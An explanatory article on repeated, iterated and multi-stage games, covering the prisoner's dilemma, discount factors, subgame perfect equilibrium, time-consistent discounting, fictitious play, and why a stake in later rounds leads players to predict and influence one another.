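# Multi-stage, iterated and repeated games: how time enters a player's objective, and why it leads to prediction and influence

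## What is a game played over time?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on other people's choices as well as their own. A game consists of players (people, firms, states or anything else that chooses), the actions available to each player, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. It doesn't have to represent money, and it can reflect concern for others. If someone cares about a stranger's welfare, their payoff is higher when the stranger is better off.

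The simplest games last one round, in which each player chooses once without seeing the others' choices and then receives a payoff. Most real dealings last longer. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* opens with two construction firms that bid against each other for city contracts every quarter, so each can respond to how the other behaved last time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, points out that patient players in this position may act in ways that look irrational when only the current round is considered. Multi-stage, iterated and repeated games differ in what each player tries to maximise, but they all proceed in rounds and share one vocabulary.

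### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play the same game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game a story about prisoners to make it accessible to psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version with two bank robbers in separate cells. Each can confess or stay silent. Confessing shortens a robber's sentence whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent.

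Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they replace the prison terms with numerical payoffs. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best reply to either action, and because the table is symmetric, it is also Column's. Row can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs, and neither player gains anything by predicting the other's action in a single round of this game.

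A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. The other three outcomes are not equilibria, because each includes at least one cooperator who would do better by defecting. The dilemma is that the only equilibrium gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

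The argument for a single round depends only on the order of the four payoffs (from highest to lowest: lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, betrayed cooperator). When payoffs are added across rounds, their sizes matter too. With these numbers, two players who take turns exploiting each other would each get 5 and 0 alternately, a simple average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating. If the lone defector's payoff were 7, taking turns would average 3.5 and beat steady cooperation.

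### From actions to strategies

When players meet for many rounds, the game they play in a given round is the stage game. The history is the record of past play that a player can observe. Unless stated otherwise, every player sees all past actions, which is called perfect monitoring.

A history differs from a state, which is a feature of the situation that affects present and future payoffs and that may change with the players' actions. For example, when two fleets fish the same waters, the stock of fish is a state, because this year's catch changes next year's stock and therefore next year's payoffs. By contrast, the lecture notes *MA3662 Lecture 13* describe the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a game with a single state, in which the players return to the same table of payoffs after every round. Earlier rounds can still affect later ones, but only because the players choose to respond to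 what happened before.

A strategy is a plan for every history, meaning every possible record of earlier play. It fixes an action, or probabilities for choosing among actions, for the first round, when the history is empty, and for each history that could precede a later round. If two players meet twice in the prisoner's dilemma, the first round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy has to settle five choices, one for the first round and one for the second round after each outcome. Three rounds require 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 choices, which allows about two million strategies even without randomising. The number can still be very large when players have limited memory. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod whose strategies looked back only three rounds. Each strategy had to cover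 70 histories, which makes 2⁷⁰ possible strategies, more than a billion trillion.

A plan that leaves out any possible history, even one that seems unlikely, is not a strategy. A player who intends always to cooperate must still specify what to do after defecting. Without those instructions, we can't tell whether departing from the plan would benefit the player, because we don't know what would follow.

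Two strategies for the prisoner's dilemma appear often in the literature. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's move from the previous round.

### Adding up payoffs

To compare strategies, a player needs a way to score a stream of payoffs. Adding them up works for ten rounds but fails if play never ends, because 3 per round and 1 per round both sum to infinity, even though the first is better.

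The usual remedy is a discount factor, written δ (delta), a number from 0 up to but not including 1 by which a payoff's weight is multiplied for each round of delay. A payoff now counts in full, a payoff next round counts δ times as much, and a payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much. If the first round is round 0 and uₜ is the payoff in round t, the total is

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + … = Σ δᵗuₜ

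If a player receives 3 every round and δ = 0.9, the discounted payoffs are 3, 2.7, 2.43 and so on. Their total is 3 × S, where S = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + ⋯. Multiplying S by δ gives the same series without its leading 1, so S − δS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, S is 10 and the stream of payoffs is worth 3 × 10 = 30. Roughly two thirds of that comes from the first ten rounds. At δ = 0.5 the same stream is worth 6, and at δ = 0 it is worth 3, because only the current round counts.

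A total of 30 is awkward to set beside a table whose largest entry is 5. Authors therefore often multiply the total by 1 − δ, which gives the normalised average:

(1 − δ) Σ δᵗuₜ

Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, uses this form because it puts payoffs in the long game and the stage game on the same scale. The steady 3 now scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. Since 1 − δ is the same positive number for every stream, multiplying by it never changes which stream a player prefers.

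The result is a weighted average in which earlier rounds count for more, so the order of payoffs matters. At δ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and they add up to 1. Consider a player who receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on forever. Each 5 has δ² times the weight of the one before, so the discounted total is 5/(1 − δ²), or about 26.3. The normalised average is 2.63, slightly above the plain average of 2.5, because the 5 comes first. If the 0 comes first, the total falls to about 23.7 and the normalised average to 2.37.

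*Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, also discounts the first payoff, so the steady payoff of 3 totals 27 under its convention. Every total shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

### Impatience or the chance of stopping

The discount factor can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, it measures impatience. The game will certainly continue, but the player prefers a payoff now to the same payoff later, just as money is worth more now because it can earn interest.

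On the second reading, the player is perfectly patient but does not know how long the game will last. After each round, there is a probability δ that another follows. Round 1 therefore takes place with probability δ, round 2 with probability δ² because play must continue twice, and round t with probability δᵗ. A round that never happens gives no payoff, so the payoff uₜ is worth δᵗuₜ on average. Adding these up over all rounds gives Σ δᵗuₜ, the same sum as before.

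The expected number of rounds is the sum of the probabilities that each round takes place, 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). If the chance of continuing, δ, is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, so a payoff of 3 per round gives an expected total of 30.

Nash had seen the equivalence by the time Flood wrote up the hundred-round experiment. Flood printed Nash's comments on a draft as a footnote to the 1952 report. In them, Nash distinguishes a game with a fixed number of rounds from one of indefinite length, which he treats as having either a fixed chance of ending or a fixed rate of interest. He also describes the strategy now called grim trigger, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Both readings can apply at once. If an impatient player has a discount factor of 0.95 and the game continues with probability 0.95 after each round, the player discounts by the product,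 about 0.90.

The readings of δ give the same expected total, but individual plays of the game can look very different. If δ stands for impatience, play never stops, whereas if it stands for the chance of continuing, most plays at δ = 0.9 end within seven rounds and a few last fifty or more. The chance of continuing must also stay the same from round to round. The game ahead then always looks like the whole game, and a player who has survived twenty rounds can expect as many more as at the start. The main defence of using a game with infinitely many rounds is that it is a reasonable model of a game whose last round nobody can name in advance.

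*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) describes discounting as the standard criterion in economics and sets out two complaints about it. Discounted models typically cannot rule out any combination of actions, so they are of little use for predicting how people will behave. Their predictions also depend on every player knowing the exact value of δ, knowing that the others know it, and so on. The second complaint led many theorists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, to prefer criteria without discounting, a response the paper considers excessive.

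### Equilibrium after every history

The idea of a best reply also applies to strategies. A strategy is a best reply if no other strategy gives the player a higher total against what the others plan to do, and a Nash equilibrium is again a set of mutual best replies. What the players plan to do after a defection matters even if no one ever defects. Two players will cooperate forever if both use tit for tat, both use grim trigger, or both cooperate unconditionally. The first two pairs are Nash equilibria when δ is high enough, but the unconditional pair is not an equilibrium at any positive δ, because either player could defect in every round and collect 5 instead of 3 without any consequence.

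A Nash equilibrium in a long game can nevertheless rest on a plan that a player would not want to carry out. It tests each strategy only from the first round, along the course that play will actually take. Subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter. It requires, in the words of Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, "a Nash equilibrium following every possible history", including histories that never occur if everyone sticks to the plan. (A subgame is what remains of the game after a given history.)

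Tit for tat shows the difference, because with these payoffs two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one. Let δ be 0.9. If both players use tit for tat from the first round, each earns 30, and neither can do better by switching strategy alone. But suppose Column defects once, perhaps by mistake, while Row cooperates. Under tit for tat each player copies the other's last move, so Row defects in the next round while Column cooperates, and they swap moves every round after that. Row's payoffs from that point are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which are worth 26.3. If Row ignores the defection and cooperates instead, both players cooperate from then on and Row earns 30. Row therefore does better by forgiving Column than by following tit for tat. MIT OpenCourseWare reaches the same conclusion with slightly different numbers.

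Grim trigger does better here. After any defection both players intend to defect for ever, and defecting is each one's best reply to a partner who will defect no matter what. Whether it is worth cooperating until then depends on δ. Both players will plan to defect for ever only if the strategy also makes the first defector keep defecting, as it does in *Reputation and Repeated Games*. In the looser version in *MA3662 Lecture 13*, a player reacts only to the other's defections. Someone who had just defected would then have to cooperate in the next round against a partner who was certain to defect, and would get 0 instead of the 1 from defecting.

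## What is each player trying to maximise in the three kinds of game?

Grim trigger keeps two players cooperating only if they care about what they will earn later. A player who cares only about the current round will defect against any strategy, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. A patient player and an impatient one who face the same opponent and the same payoffs differ in their objective, which is the quantity a player tries to maximise when choosing an action.

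A player has a different objective in multi-stage, iterated and repeated games. In the table, aₜ stands for the actions all players take in round t, and the superscript t in uᵗ labels the stage and is not a power.

| Kind of game | Stage games | What a player maximises when choosing in round t |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage | May differ | uᵗ(aₜ) |
| Iterated | Always the same | u(aₜ) |
| Repeated | Always the same | u(aₜ) + δu(aₜ₊₁) + δ²u(aₜ₊₂) + … |

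In a multi-stage game, two firms might set prices one month and choose a technical standard the next, using one payoff function, u⁰, for the prices and another, u¹, for the standard. An iterated game has a single payoff function, which the player maximises in each round as though that round were the entire game. In a repeated game, the player maximises one total over the whole path of play, Σδᵗu(aₜ), so a low payoff now can be worth accepting for higher ones later.

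### How authors use the terms

Authors use these names differently. Many treat "iterated" and "repeated" as synonyms, and textbooks usually add up the stages of a multi-stage game instead of judging each one alone. *Tadelis Chapter 9 multistage games* (2020), for example, defines a player's payoff as the discounted sum over all the stages. Its Prisoner-Revenge Game is a prisoner's dilemma followed by a second stage in which the players can retaliate. If player 1 betrays player 2 for a payoff of 5 and then loses 4 in the second stage, the total is 5 − 4δ, where δ is the discount factor. The betrayal looks good if player 1 judges the first stage alone, but the total is only 1.4 when δ is 0.9.

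Other definitions assign a payoff to the whole course of play and don't require that payoff to be a sum. Makris and Renou (2021) take this approach in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, and count repeated games and stochastic games (in which the state can change from round to round) as multi-stage games. An example in the textbook chapters *Sequential Games* suggests why the broader definition is useful. Ann first decides whether to play a game with Bob. If she stays out, both get 2. If she enters, each picks one of two activities without seeing the other's choice. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if both pick her favourite, the payoffs are reversed if both pick his, and both get 0 if their choices differ. Entering has no payoff of its own, so Ann has to consider what comes next to compare it with the 2 she gets for staying out.

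These definitions work when players always look ahead, but separate terms help when some players don't. *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play* (Fudenberg and Takahashi, 2011) makes the same distinction without using the word "iterated". Its players consider only the current payoff, so they treat each round as a separate game.

### Which rewards count for which decision?

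The three objectives combine two choices: which payoff function applies in each round, and how much weight a decision gives to payoffs in other rounds. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write the weights as a grid, which they call a discount matrix. It has one number for every pair of decision and reward. If w(n, i) is the weight that the decision in round n gives to the reward in round i, then a player choosing in round n ranks plans by

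w(n, n)uₙ + w(n, n+1)uₙ₊₁ + w(n, n+2)uₙ₊₂ + …

The sum starts at round n because no decision can change a reward that has already arrived. Dashes mark those entries below.

For a player who judges each round alone, every decision gives full weight to its own reward and none to later ones:

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
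| Decision 2 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Decision 3 | – | – | – | 1 |

This grid describes multi-stage and iterated games alike. They differ only in the payoffs that the weights multiply, since a multi-stage game can have a new payoff function in each column. A player in a repeated game with δ = 0.9 has positive weights to the right of the diagonal as well:

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
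|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Decision 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Decision 2 | – | – | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Decision 3 | – | – | – | 0.729 |

A textbook multi-stage game combines the second grid with changing payoff functions, so the disagreement over the name is about which grid goes with that name.

The second grid measures every weight from round 0. A player who has reached round 2 might instead measure from there, writing 1 and 0.9 in place of 0.81 and 0.729. This divides the whole row by 0.81, which, like normalising the total, doesn't change the ranking of plans.

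An iterated game can be described as a repeated game with δ = 0 only if the player restarts the sum in each round. Each new round then has a weight of 1 when it arrives, which produces the first grid. If the sum is instead measured once, from round 0, the total with δ = 0 is just u₀, and nothing the player does after round 0 affects it.

### When the weights are consistent over time

Restarting the sum matters only when δ is zero, and Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem explains why. Weights are time-consistent if a player who forms the best plan in round 0 never wants to change it merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when each row of the grid is a multiple of the first row, counting only the rewards still to come.

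The change of units above gives one half of the proof, because rows that are multiples of each other rank all remaining plans in the same way. For the other half, suppose that two rows are not multiples. For example, a player in round 0 gives equal weight to rewards in rounds 5 and 6, but in round 5 gives the later reward only half the weight of the earlier one. If the choice is between 10 in round 5 and 15 in round 6, the player in round 0 plans to wait for the 15. In round 5 the 15 is worth only 7.5, so the player takes the 10. Whenever two rows have different ratios, some pair of rewards has a ratio between them and causes a reversal like this.

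In many models, the weight on a reward depends only on the length of the delay. Let w(k) be the weight on a reward k rounds away. In round 0, the rewards in rounds 1 and 2 have weights w(1) and w(2). One round later, the same rewards have weights w(0) and w(1). Their relative weight stays the same only if w(1)/w(0) = w(2)/w(1). Repeating the argument for later rounds shows that each weight must be the same fraction, δ, of the one before it. As Lattimore and Hutter note, Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule of this type. Hyperbolic weights, which fall steeply at first and then more gently, are inconsistent.

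If weights belong to dates instead of delays, other patterns are consistent too. A player who counts rounds 0 to 9 equally and ignores everything afterwards has the same weights in every row. But if a player always counts only the current round and the next one, the window moves, and the player can do very badly. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting*, a player can wait or cash in once, for 1/2 in the first round, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. The player with the moving window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next round and waits. In the second round the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, so the player waits again. The player keeps waiting for ever and earns nothing.

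For a player with δ = 0.9, cashing in is worth 0.5 in the first round, 0.6 in the second, 0.6075 in the third and 0.583 in the fourth, so this player plans to stop in the third round and does so. A fully myopic player takes the 1/2 immediately, which is less than the patient player gets but more than the player who looks one round ahead gets. Looking a little way ahead can therefore be worse than not looking ahead at all if the player later departs from the plan.

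The myopic grid also fails the consistency test, because the reward in round 1 has a weight of 0 in the first row and 1 in the second, and no multiple of 0 is 1. The failure is milder here because in round 0 the player has no preference about what happens in round 1, and so has no plan for that round to overturn later.

### A prisoner's dilemma followed by a coordination game

A game with two stages is enough to make the objective matter. The first stage is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Both players see what happened, then play a coordination game:

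| | Column chooses High | Column chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses High | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The coordination game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. If both players choose High, a player who switched alone would drop from 4 to 0. If both choose Low, a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, so Low is the best reply to Low even though both players would get more if both chose High.

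Suppose each player follows this strategy: cooperate in the first stage, then choose High if both cooperated and Low otherwise. The good equilibrium is a reward for cooperation and the bad one is a punishment for defection. A player who sticks to the strategy gets 3 now and 4 later. One who defects gets 5 now and, since the other player will choose Low, can get at most 1 later. Cooperating is at least as good when

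3 + 4δ ≥ 5 + δ, so 3δ ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 2/3.

Cooperation is worth more than defection at δ = 0.9 (6.6 against 5.9) but less at δ = 0.5 (5 against 5.5). The threat to choose Low is credible because a player who expects the other to choose Low can't do better by choosing something else. The strategies therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3.

Players who judge each stage alone will defect in the first stage. They might still follow the second half of the strategy, because choosing Low after a defection is a best reply when the other player will also choose Low. They would then get 1 in each stage, while the far-sighted pair get 3 and then 4. Both pairs remember the first stage and respond to it by the same rule, but only the far-sighted players take that response into account before they act.

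Caring about the second stage makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players intend to choose High in the second stage whatever happens in the first, defecting doesn't reduce their later payoffs, so both will defect in the first stage. This is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, at any value of δ. The punishment also hurts the player who imposes it. After a defection, both players would earn 4 instead of 1 if they could agree to choose High anyway. If they expect to reach such an agreement, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection, so the calculation above holds only if they don't expect to.

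This can also work when the stages are identical. Magazinnik's *Lecture 5* gives an example in which players face the same game twice and add the two payoffs. The best joint outcome gives each player 8, but either could get 9 by departing from it. The game also has two equilibria, one giving each player 5 and the other 3. If the players plan to follow cooperation in the first round with the better equilibrium, and a departure with the worse one, cooperating yields 8 + 5 = 13 and departing only 9 + 3 = 12. This doesn't work in two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the last round and the players have no better one to offer as a reward.

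### When it makes sense to maximise round by round

A player who cares about later payoffs can still choose exactly as a myopic player would. Suppose the player's total is u + δL, where u is the payoff in this round and L is everything that follows. If L is the same whatever the player does now, the option with the highest u also has the highest total. We can then model the player as maximising each round's payoff separately.

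*Best-response dynamics* is the simplest model of this kind. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) defines a version in which play starts from any combination of actions. At each step, a randomly chosen player switches to a best response to the others' current actions, without considering how they will react to the switch.

In the coordination game, suppose Row starts at High and Column at Low. If chance picks Column to move first, Column switches to High and both earn 4 from then on. If it picks Row, Row switches to Low and both earn 1 from then on. Switching raises Row's payoff from 0 to 1, but Row could have had 4 by staying at High until Column's turn. If both players switch at the same time, each moves to the action the other has just left, so they keep failing to match and earn 0 for ever.

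Whether players reach an equilibrium therefore depends on the order of moves as well as the payoffs. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) reviews several results on games with random payoffs. Heinrich and colleagues showed that players who take turns in random order converge to an equilibrium, while players who move in a fixed rotation generally fail to reach one. Amiet and colleagues studied two-player games with many actions and found that players who always choose their best reply tend to end up in cycles. Players who switched to any better action, not necessarily the best one, reliably reached an equilibrium if there was one.

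### Fictitious play, or memory without foresight

Players in best-response dynamics look only at the latest actions. In *fictitious play*, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats the proportions as the probabilities for the next round, and chooses a best reply. The counts start from initial weights, which represent what the player believed before the first round. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, define fictitious play as a process of myopic learning.

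They illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Each player starts with a weight of 1 on A and √2, about 1.41, on B, so both expect B and choose A. The observed action then adds 1 to its own weight:

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Both choose | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | B | 0 |
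| 2 | 2 | 2.41 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.41 | B | 0 |

The players alternate in step indefinitely. Each chooses A half the time, as in an equilibrium where both toss a fair coin, but they always earn 0, while the coin-tossers would average 0.5 per round. The players could spot the pattern from the history of play, but fictitious play assumes that the opponent draws every action from the same fixed probabilities, so they keep only the totals. Fudenberg and Levine think this assumption is a reasonable first guess in many situations, but they don't expect people to keep it when it fails so obviously. In *stochastic* fictitious play, players choose the best reply with high probability and other actions occasionally, so a small change in beliefs produces a small change in behaviour, which avoids the rapid cycling.

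A player's memory determines what information it uses to decide, while the weights determine which payoffs it tries to maximise. "Myopic" describes only the weights, so a myopic player can still remember a thousand rounds, predict the next action carefully and improve with experience. Block, Fudenberg and Levine study large populations of players who learn from one another without trying to influence later play, and find that long memories generally bring the population's behaviour close to a Nash equilibrium.

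Fudenberg and Takahashi point out that George Brown's 1951 work and the literature that followed it treated fictitious play as reasoning that takes place before the game, rather than as a theory of how people learn. No opponent was responding in real time, so the question of influencing one didn't come up. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts that Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the method converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Convergence here means that the average frequencies of the actions settle, even if the actions themselves keep changing.

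Convergence can be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game with ten actions per player, in which the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/∛t at best, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends the result to games in which play converges even more slowly. A proof that play eventually converges may therefore be of little use for predicting the first hundred rounds in a model of human learning.

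### Large populations and new partners

If two people play each other in every round, the assumption that L stays the same is hard to defend, because what one does today is likely to affect what the other does tomorrow. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) accept that the repeated game is the natural benchmark for a fixed pair. Their defence of myopic play applies to large populations in which players meet a new partner at random in each round and see only the results of their own matches. Your action may change how today's partner behaves, but you probably won't meet that partner, or anyone who has met them, for a long time.

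How large the population must be for a player to ignore the future depends on δ. Suppose that 100 people form random pairs in each round of the prisoner's dilemma. The chance of meeting today's partner in any later round is 1/99. With δ = 0.9, the weights on later rounds add up to 9, so the expected discounted number of future meetings is 9/99, or about 0.09. Cooperating today reduces a player's payoff by at least 1. Persuading the partner to cooperate instead of defecting adds at most 4 per meeting (the difference between getting 5 and getting 1), or about 0.36 in total. Cooperating to influence the partner therefore loses more than it can gain. With δ = 0.99, the weights add up to 99 and the expected discounted number of meetings is 1. The possible gain is then 4, so the argument for ignoring the future no longer works.

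Fudenberg and Levine describe a second setting, in which everyone learns how the population as a whole behaved. One person in a large population barely changes the overall figures, and so has little reason to depart from myopic play. They also describe how populations relate to fictitious play. If a fixed fraction of a population switches to a best reply in each period, then in the long run the population follows the same path as a pair of players using fictitious play, but at a different speed. Fictitious play slows down as the record grows, because the hundredth observation moves an average by only about one hundredth. Going from round 100 to round 1,000 therefore changes beliefs about as much as going from round 10 to round 100.

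The calculation with 100 people counts only direct meetings, but influence can also travel through other people. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) found that cooperation can still be an equilibrium in large populations whose members can't recognise one another, if punishment is contagious. A player who meets a defector begins to defect against later partners, who do the same in turn, until defection reaches the person who started it. The equilibrium does not require extreme patience, and it survives small amounts of noise. For any given δ, myopic play is still nearly optimal in a large enough population, but in a population of fixed size a sufficiently patient player may have good reason to cooperate with a stranger.

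## Why does a stake in later rounds force a player to predict them?

When punishment can spread through a population, how much a player later loses by cheating a stranger depends on how that stranger will treat later partners and how those partners will react. A myopic player can ignore these reactions, but a far-sighted player has to predict them because they determine part of the total payoff it is trying to maximise.

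### Payoff now and value later

Take the discounted total from round t onwards and separate the first payoff from the rest:

uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + … = uₜ + δ(uₜ₊₁ + δuₜ₊₂ + δ²uₜ₊₃ + …)

The bracket holds the total as the player will measure it next round. Its expected value is the continuation value, which can differ from one action to another. So for each action available now:

value of the action = expected payoff now + δ × expected continuation value after it

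The continuation value is recursive because it equals next round's payoff plus δ times the continuation value after that round. For example, at δ = 0.9 a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30 in total, which fits the recursion because 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.

The first term may already require a forecast. In the coordination game with High and Low, even a myopic player wants to know what the other will choose this round, though in the prisoner's dilemma this doesn't affect the myopic player's best choice. The second term requires a forecast of how the others will respond in later rounds to each action the player could take now. A player with two actions needs two such forecasts, including one for the action the player ends up not taking.

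Suppose Column is about to cooperate. Write V(C) for Row's continuation value after cooperating and V(D) for the value after defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 + δV(C) ≥ 5 + δV(D), or

δ(V(C) − V(D)) ≥ 2

If Column is about to defect, the 2 becomes a 1. Row can read both numbers from the payoff table, but not the difference V(C) − V(D), because it depends on Column's strategy. Row only needs to know whether this difference is large enough, not the exact value of V(C) or V(D).

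### Adding the future to the payoff table

Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, turn the recursion into a new table for each round, which they call an augmented game. Each entry is the stage payoff plus the discounted continuation value that the players' strategies imply. If both players use grim trigger and δ is 0.9, mutual cooperation leads to a continuation value of 30 each and anything else leads to 10 each. Before any defection, the augmented game is therefore:

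| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Row defects | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Defecting is no longer always the best reply. If Column cooperates, Row gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting. But after a defection, the continuation value is 10 whatever the players do next, so every entry is the stage payoff plus 9. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 12, a lone defector gets 14, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The stage payoffs and δ are the same in both tables, so the change comes only from the forecast of later play.

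A pair of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when, after every history, the actions it prescribes are an equilibrium of that history's augmented game. The continuation values can't be arbitrary, because play after each history must itself be an equilibrium. Burkov and Chaib-draa's algorithm uses this requirement to rule out payoffs. It starts with a box containing every conceivable pair of payoffs, cuts it into smaller boxes, and discards those that no current action can support with continuation values from the remaining boxes.

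### Testing one departure at a time

The augmented game assumes that a player who departs from the strategy now will follow it again from the next round. But a player could depart twice, in every tenth round, or for ever, and there are infinitely many such plans. The *one-shot deviation principle* makes it unnecessary to check them. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) states the principle for discounted repeated games: a set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by changing one action and then returning to their strategy.

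*Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) proves the single-deviation principle for a wider class of multi-stage games, provided that payoffs are "continuous at infinity". This means that two courses of play that agree for long enough have almost the same total payoffs. Discounting guarantees this when stage payoffs stay within fixed limits. With stage payoffs between 0 and 5 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, two courses of play that agree for the first 44 rounds can differ in total by at most 0.9⁴⁴ × 50, which is less than 0.5.

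The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that no single departure from the strategy raises the player's total, but that some other plan beats the strategy by 1. Returning to the strategy after 44 rounds changes the plan's total by less than 0.5, so the shortened plan still beats the strategy by more than 0.5. After the last round in which the shortened plan departs, the player follows the strategy, so this is a single departure and, by assumption, gains nothing. Replacing it with the prescribed action therefore doesn't lower the total, and the departure before it becomes the last one. After at most 44 replacements, the player is back at the original strategy with a total no lower than the shortened plan's, which contradicts the gain of more than 0.5.

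Without discounting, the principle can fail. Lecture notes from NYU describe a one-player game in which the player chooses a or b in every round, forever, and gets 1 for choosing a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Someone who always chooses b gets 0, and switching to a once, or even a thousand times, still gives 0. No single change helps, even though always choosing a would give 1. The 44-round cut doesn't work here because the payoff depends entirely on the infinite tail. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) points out that the standard proofs for infinite games rely on continuity assumptions that amount to discounting beyond some finite horizon. In discounted games, the test gives the same result whether it allows one departure, finitely many or infinitely many, according to *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application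 to Quantitative Reachability* (2015).

The test also identifies threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma that Burkov and Chaib-draa use in both works, Player 2 gets −1 when betrayed while cooperating but −2 when both defect. Two grim-trigger players are still in a Nash equilibrium if they are patient enough. But once Player 1 has defected, grim trigger requires Player 2 to keep defecting and get −2 in every round. Cooperating once would give Player 2 −1 in that round and change nothing afterwards, so Player 2 gains by not punishing, and the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

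### Best replies to grim trigger and tit for tat

Suppose Row faces a grim-trigger player and neither has defected yet. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). If Row defects, the payoff is 5 now and at most 1 in each later round, because Column will never cooperate again. Cooperation pays when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting gains a player 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, those losses have a total present value of exactly 2, which cancels the gain. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because after ten rounds of cooperation the rest of the game is the same as it was at the start, and so are the gain and losses from defecting.

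A tit-for-tat player can be won back, which gives Row more options. Column's next move depends only on Row's last one, so Row always faces one of two situations, in which Column is about to cooperate or about to defect. A best reply can use a fixed action for each. From a cooperative start this leaves three courses of play to compare:

| Row's plan | Row's payoffs | Total | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
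|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 5.25 | 6 | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − δ²) | 5.21 | 6.67 | 26.3 |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − δ) | 3.75 | 6 | 30 |

Alternating is at least as good as always defecting when 5 ≥ (5 − 4δ)(1 + δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4. Always cooperating is at least as good as alternating when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 2/3. Row should therefore always defect when δ is below 1/4, alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate when it is above 2/3.

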